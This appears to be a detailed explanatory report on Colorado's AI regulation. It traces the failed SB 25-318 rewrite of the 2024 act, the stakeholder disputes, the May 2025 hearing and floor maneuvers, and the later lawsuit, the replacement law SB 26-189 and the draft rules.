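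Suppose a property manager with 300 employees worldwide buys a tenant-screening tool and later uses another tool to screen job applicants. To qualify for either exemption, the manager must use the tool only in ways the developer has disclosed, give consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer has supplied, and use a tool that does not continue learning from the manager's data. For the tenant exemption, neither the manager nor the developer may train the tool on that data at all. If the manager meets these conditions, its duties as a deployer are as follows.

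| Period | Tenants, with meaningful human review | Tenants, fully automated | External job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–December 2026 | Notices | Notices, correction, limited appeal | None |
| January 2027–March 2028 | Notices | Notices, impact assessment and annual review | None |
| April 2028–March 2029 | Notices, website statement | All of the above, plus risk program and website statement | None |
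| From April 2029 | Notices, website statement | As in the previous period | Same duties as for tenants |

In the fully automated case, tenants would have gained the right to correct their data and appeal in May 2026, lost it in January 2027 on the day the attorney general's power to enforce the law began, and regained it in April 2028. Legislative Council Staff described the relief for small deployers as a further postponement, which is probably what the sponsors meant. But under the bill's text, the exemption starts only in 2027, after the right has taken effect.

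If the manager fails the conditions, it would lose the exemptions. It would then have the full set of duties for its automated tenant screening from January 2027, and would have to provide notices for its hiring tool from May 2026. The hiring exemption also would not cover using the tool to choose which existing employees to promote. Even with the exemption, the manager would have to obey employment discrimination law, and people using any recruiting chatbot would have to be told from 2027 that it was AI, unless that was obvious.

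### How the bill handled the firm disagreements

Zweifel-Keegan recounts that Scherer, who had argued for the public interest groups on the Colorado AI Impact Task Force, said "industry got nearly all of the changes it wanted" but that the law's foundation was still there and still strong. The result on the seven disputes that the task force had been unable to resolve was more mixed than the quoted words suggest.

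Industry did best on the duty of care. It had asked for a weaker duty, and the bill would have removed the duty altogether. The bill's definition of discrimination was also close to the one industry wanted, and the bill omitted the groups' proposed ban on discriminatory systems, which might have balanced the narrower definition. Industry would also have gained most from the changes to the small business exemption and the right of appeal, though appeals would have stayed with companies instead of moving to the attorney general.

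The public interest groups did better on enforcement. Industry had sought 90 days' warning before any lawsuit, but the bill instead offered a tighter version of the existing defense. It capped that defense at 1,000 affected consumers, a partial win for the groups, which had wanted a cap of 100. The bill kept the trade secret exemption without the "confidential or proprietary" language industry wanted, and it would have required any company that withheld information to say so, give its reason and disclose the rest. The attorney general would have kept broad power to make rules and gained express authority to clarify what counted as a consequential decision.

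Rodriguez and Titone compromised on the remaining disputes. Companies would still have had to give notice when AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision, but the new test would have let those with meaningful human review avoid most of the internal work. Industry had asked for a delay until 1 February 2027. The bill would have granted almost exactly that for most duties, but would have delayed the notice requirements by only three months.

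The bill would not have addressed two long-standing complaints. The groups had wanted consumers and local district attorneys to be able to sue under the law, but the bill would not have allowed it. It also would have left the broad definition of an AI system unchanged, despite the promise in the June 2024 letter to narrow it.

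## Why did the bill and the attempts at delay fail?

None of the nine witnesses who testified on SB 25-318 supported it. Business groups thought it left the 2024 act too burdensome, the Colorado AFL-CIO was only neutral, and on 5 May Rodriguez asked the committee to kill his own bill. An attempt the next night to delay the act probably had the votes to pass the House, but its backers began about 90 minutes before a midnight deadline, and Titone used up the remaining time.

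### Who wanted what

Rodriguez met with the opposing camps twice a week early in the session and three times a week as he finished his draft, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado Senate introduces bill aimed at fixing 2024 artificial intelligence* (2025). When they could not agree on the last points, he made what he called "an executive decision" on the text. He refused to exempt deployers or to remove employment from the law, which were two of the technology groups' largest requests.

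The Colorado Technology Association opposed the result. Its president, Brittany Morris Saunders, told the committee that Colorado was still the only state with such a law. This made her worry about competitiveness, but she was more concerned about how companies would implement the law. She wanted the start date moved to the end of 2026, as reported in KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025).

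Technology executives were harsher outside the hearing. Sternberg called the bill "a last-minute, poorly executed patch". Bryan Leach, who runs Ibotta, told The Colorado Sun that Rodriguez had gone back on the June 2024 letter and that the bill would substantially raise small businesses' costs. Leach was right about the letter in at least two respects. The bill kept the broad definition of AI and expanded the proactive disclosures that the signatories had promised to replace.

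His point about costs holds for only some small businesses. A company with 30 employees would have had to write fuller notices and would probably have lost its exemption from impact assessments, while one with 300 would have gained new exemptions. Chris Erickson of the venture capital firm Range Ventures complained, more accurately, that much of this relief was temporary. He also wondered whether national employers would still hire remote workers in Colorado if that meant complying with a law no other state had.

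TechNet asked for amendments. Barko objected mainly that "substantial factor" remained ambiguous, according to TSS Colorado's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. TechNet's members had hoped the law would apply only where no human reviewed the decision. The bill's "principal basis" test only partly met this hope, because companies with human review would still have had to send notices. Barko also thought that seven days was too little time for companies to fix their violations and that trade secret protection was too weak.

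The Colorado General Assembly's record of the hearing also lists the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce as opposed and the Information Technology Industry Council, a national trade group, as seeking amendments. It does not give their reasons. KUNC reported that other business groups accepted the idea of guardrails but thought the deadline was too close and too many questions remained unanswered.

School groups also feared legal trouble "simply for using everyday software", and public colleges warned that the law could stifle research. Both told Colorado Politics that the negotiators had left them out, although schools had a seat on the task force. Rodriguez replied that they had never brought him their concerns.

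Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO testified that industry had received "90% of what they wanted" and still wasn't satisfied, because technology companies could not agree on how the state should regulate them. Rodriguez told Colorado Politics that a draft covered 90% of what Polis had sought. Neither figure seems to come from a count. Industry had won most of what it asked for on the duty of care, but it had lost on trade secrets and the 90-day right to cure.

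Scherer still saw a strong foundation in the law but was disappointed that public interest groups had won only a fraction of what they requested. He told The Colorado Sun that the technology industry was "feeling buoyed by their power in D.C." and that the bill "might be the best we can get right now". Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports called it "a quintessential compromise bill". Vivek Krishnamurthy, a law professor who had served on the task force, saw nothing on first reading that made it a win for people who wanted more accountability. He gave too little credit to the fuller notices and the ban on using systems whose decisions a company could not accurately explain.

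Weiser, whose office would have had to enforce the law, was the most consequential critic. His written testimony, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), called the bill inadequate and recommended a one-year delay if legislators could not fix it before the session ended. He wanted developers, rather than deployers, to carry out impact assessments, and suggested that deployers might only have to disclose their use of AI in consequential decisions. He argued that many kinds of deployers were unprepared to do the assessments, and that policing them all would be "a massive enforcement challenge".

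In the tenant-screening example, the software company would then assess the tool, and the property manager would only tell applicants about it. That would save the manager a lot of work, but nobody would have a duty to assess how the manager's staff used the scores on their applicants, which the software company cannot easily see. Weiser's position had changed a lot since 2024, when his office complained that the original bill had too few guardrails.

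### Would the bill have covered every card payment?

Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association also asked for amendments at the hearing. Banks use computer systems to stop suspicious payments, and she put the previous year's credit card fraud at $275 million. KUNC quoted her as saying that "every transaction denied or approved" on a credit card, debit card or checking account would now come under the bill. She said banks would have to notify a customer each time they refused a payment as fraudulent.

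The Colorado General Assembly's introduced version of the bill gave her some support. It listed "banking transactions" among the services that a consequential decision could concern. It did exclude anti-fraud tools from the high-risk category, although Barko complained that there was no such exemption. The exclusion applied only if the tool neither made a consequential decision nor was a substantial factor in one. Software that automatically declines a payment makes the decision itself, so the exclusion would not cover it if declining that payment is a consequential decision. The bill also required a notice before "each time" a company used a high-risk system to make such a decision, which is awkward for card payments.

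Waller was wrong to say "every". She said the bill had changed the meaning of a consequential decision to include the denial of a good or service, but that wording came from the definition of an *adverse* decision, which determined who was owed an explanation afterwards. It did not widen the range of decisions the law covered. A consequential decision still had to have a material legal or similarly significant effect. Blocking a rent payment might have such an effect, but declining a card for a $5 coffee that the customer then buys with another card hardly would. A bank that approved a payment would have had no adverse decision to explain.

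Two other provisions are relevant to the claim. Under the first, the law could not restrict a company's ability to prevent, detect or respond to fraud. A bank might have relied on this to withhold details that would help a thief, but it would have had to tell the customer that it was withholding something, and on what basis. The second was the banks' existing safe harbor, which the bill would have tightened. A bank would have counted as compliant only if its regulators' rules on AI required it, among other things, to notify affected consumers that it was using an AI system.

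Banks would therefore probably have had to send notices for some blocked payments, but it was unclear which ones. Legislators could have solved most of this by exempting fraud checks without conditions, or the attorney general could have clarified the requirement by rule. This drafting problem does not explain why the bill failed.

### The hearing on 5 May

Rodriguez opened the hearing at 11:23 a.m. by distributing a substitute for the whole bill. He planned to drop the rewrite and just delay the act's start date from 1 February to 14 April 2026. The 2026 session was due to open on 14 January, so legislators would have had three months to amend the act before it applied, instead of less than three weeks.

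Five witnesses then opposed the bill, four speaking for the Colorado Technology Association and one for the Denver Metro Chamber. TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council and the bankers asked for amendments, and the AFL-CIO was neutral. Rodriguez asked Saunders whether the bill was at least an improvement. She answered that her board had considered that question, and would have asked for amendments rather than opposing the bill if it had thought the bill was one. KUNC's reporters thought the association's opposition changed Rodriguez's mind about the April date.

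Rodriguez never moved his substitute during the 51-minute hearing. Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican who had sat on the task force, offered an amendment to delay the act until 1 January 2027, which was close to what the association wanted. It failed 3–4 on party lines, with Rodriguez voting no. Less than a minute later, Rodriguez moved to postpone his own bill indefinitely. The motion passed 5–2, with Larry Liston, a Republican, joining the four Democrats (Colorado General Assembly, *Votes SB25-318*, 2025).

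News reports described the bill's failure loosely. KUNC wrote that the committee "rejected" the bill, although it also explained that Rodriguez, the sponsor, had asked for this. Kiowa County Press (2025) wrote that the bill "died on the calendar". It is also misleading to say that the Senate rejected SB 25-318, because the full Senate never voted on it.

Rodriguez told the committee that he had realized a couple of weeks earlier that the bill was not reaching a consensus. He had introduced it anyway, hoping for a late breakthrough, TSS Colorado reported. He said that neither side was happy with it and that an industry "that's never been regulated" had fought it. The lack of consensus explains why he gave up on the rewrite, but not why he also refused the delay that Weiser and the technology association both wanted. One likely reason is that the February date put pressure on companies to compromise,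 and a long delay would have removed that pressure. Titone made a similar argument the next day, though Rodriguez did not put it that way at the hearing.

### The governor's letter

The bill's failure seems to have surprised Polis, who told a reporter that afternoon that he had no update yet. Later that day he and five other Democrats wrote to legislators asking them to "take action now" and delay the act until January 2027. The others were Weiser, Denver mayor Mike Johnston, US senator Michael Bennet and US representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen. Bennet and Weiser were running against each other to succeed Polis as governor. The six argued that a delay would give consumer advocates, businesses and other states time to work out a balanced framework that did not drive companies away.

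None of the letter's signers could introduce a bill, and the letter came too late for a new one. To revive SB 25-318, the Senate would have had to vote on it twice that same Monday, but it had already turned to other business.

### The night of 6 May

Supporters of a delay now needed a bill that was already moving through the legislature. They chose SB 25-322, which dealt with how the attorney general handles discovery requests, or demands for evidence in a lawsuit. The Senate had passed it 35–0 that Tuesday, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Management of Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infrastructure* (2025). A House committee sent it to the floor that afternoon on a motion from Titone. The House had to give it preliminary approval by midnight, because the final vote had to be on a separate day and the session ended on Wednesday.

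At about 10:30 p.m., Representative William Lindstedt, a Democrat, offered an amendment to add the delay. Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025) credits the amendment to Representative Shannon Bird, the bill's House sponsor, but the official text, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* (2025), names Lindstedt. Bird spoke in support of the amendment, which may have caused the confusion.

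The amendment broadened the bill's title to cover the AI law and moved most of the act's dates to 1 January 2027. It kept the February 2026 date for telling consumers that they were interacting with an AI system, but added a requirement that companies also disclose that the system was the principal basis for a consequential decision. Read literally, the new requirement made little sense for a chatbot that made no decisions, and the amendment did not define "principal basis".

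In TSS Colorado's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025), Lindstedt said that "cooler heads must prevail". He argued that school districts, businesses, colleges and members of Congress had all asked legislators to get the rules right, and that legislators had failed to do so that year. Without more time, he said, people might lose their jobs and legislators might have to return for a special session.

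Titone replied that companies had already had plenty of time to work out how to comply. If they got more, she said, they would try to have the law repealed, because there was so much money to be made without it. She thought keeping the February date would make everyone work harder over the summer and fall to have a bill ready by January. She was also annoyed that industry leaders had called legislators in alarm only after Rodriguez killed the bill.

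Titone and Lindstedt both wanted the act revised, but they disagreed about whether a near deadline would produce a deal or only a bad law. Titone was right that companies had known the act's requirements for a year, but there were still no rules explaining those requirements, and Rodriguez, Polis and Weiser had all promised that the text would change. Lindstedt offered no evidence for his claim about job losses in the remarks that reporters quoted. Titone also conceded part of Lindstedt's case by proposing a shorter delay, to 14 April 2026, but that proposal failed.

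Majority Leader Monica Duran had limited the debate to one hour, and after 11:30 the House approved the amended bill on a voice vote. The House debates bills at this stage as a "committee of the whole", which includes every member, and it still had to adopt that committee's report. Members can propose changes to the report. Duran moved to cut off these proposals, but her motion failed 30–34.

Representative Yara Zokaie, a Democrat allied with Titone, then moved to amend the report to show that SB 25-322 had lost. Her motion failed 18–46. A second amendment failed 12–52 at 11:52 p.m., according to the time stamp in the Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote SB25-322* (2025). Titone was speaking unhurriedly about a third amendment when Duran interrupted her at 11:59 and postponed the remaining business until Wednesday. SB 25-322 died, along with its original provisions on discovery.

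Duran could not let the debate run on. House Speaker Julie McCluskie explained the next day that adjourning even a minute after midnight would have ended the session, with more than a dozen other bills still needing final votes. Republicans still protested the interruption, and the House voted 63–1 to print their protest in its journal.

The votes suggest that most members wanted the delay, or at least did not want to kill the bill that contained it. Of the 46 who voted to keep SB 25-322 alive, at least 16 had not voted to cut off amendments. Some of them may have objected to limiting debate. Government Technology's *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025) notes that leaders usually limit debate to an hour only on fiercely partisan bills that Republicans are filibustering. Titone's tactic would probably have failed if the House had had even one more day.

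### What followed

Polis put the AI law on the agenda of a special session in August 2025. A tentative deal on a rewrite collapsed over how liable developers and deployers should be for discrimination, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). Rodriguez settled for moving the start date to 30 June 2026, and Titone took her name off the bill in protest.

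The National Law Review (2026) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on 9 April 2026, partly on free speech grounds, and that the US Justice Department joined the suit. On 27 April the court approved an agreement to suspend enforcement. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the agreement as protecting xAI.

SB 26-189 replaced the act in May, with its requirements due to apply from 1 January 2027. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) was still announcing the old law on 8 June. A Taiwanese news report by 葉安庭 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, summarizes how the new law settled the main disputes:

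| Dispute | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision, including by scoring or recommending |
| Consumer rights | Notice beforehand; after an adverse outcome, an explanation within 30 days, data correction and a right to request meaningful human review |
| Liability | Developers and deployers share it according to fault in suits under state anti-discrimination law |
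| Right to cure | 60 days, until 2030, except for deliberate or repeated violations |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only |

Weiser's office published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. It promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules, which had not yet been issued. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer groups wanted stronger rules.

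xAI's suit was still pending on 8 October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The parties had agreed to wait until the attorney general made rules for the 2024 act or any successor, the law firm Baker McKenzie reported, so the final rules could restart the case.
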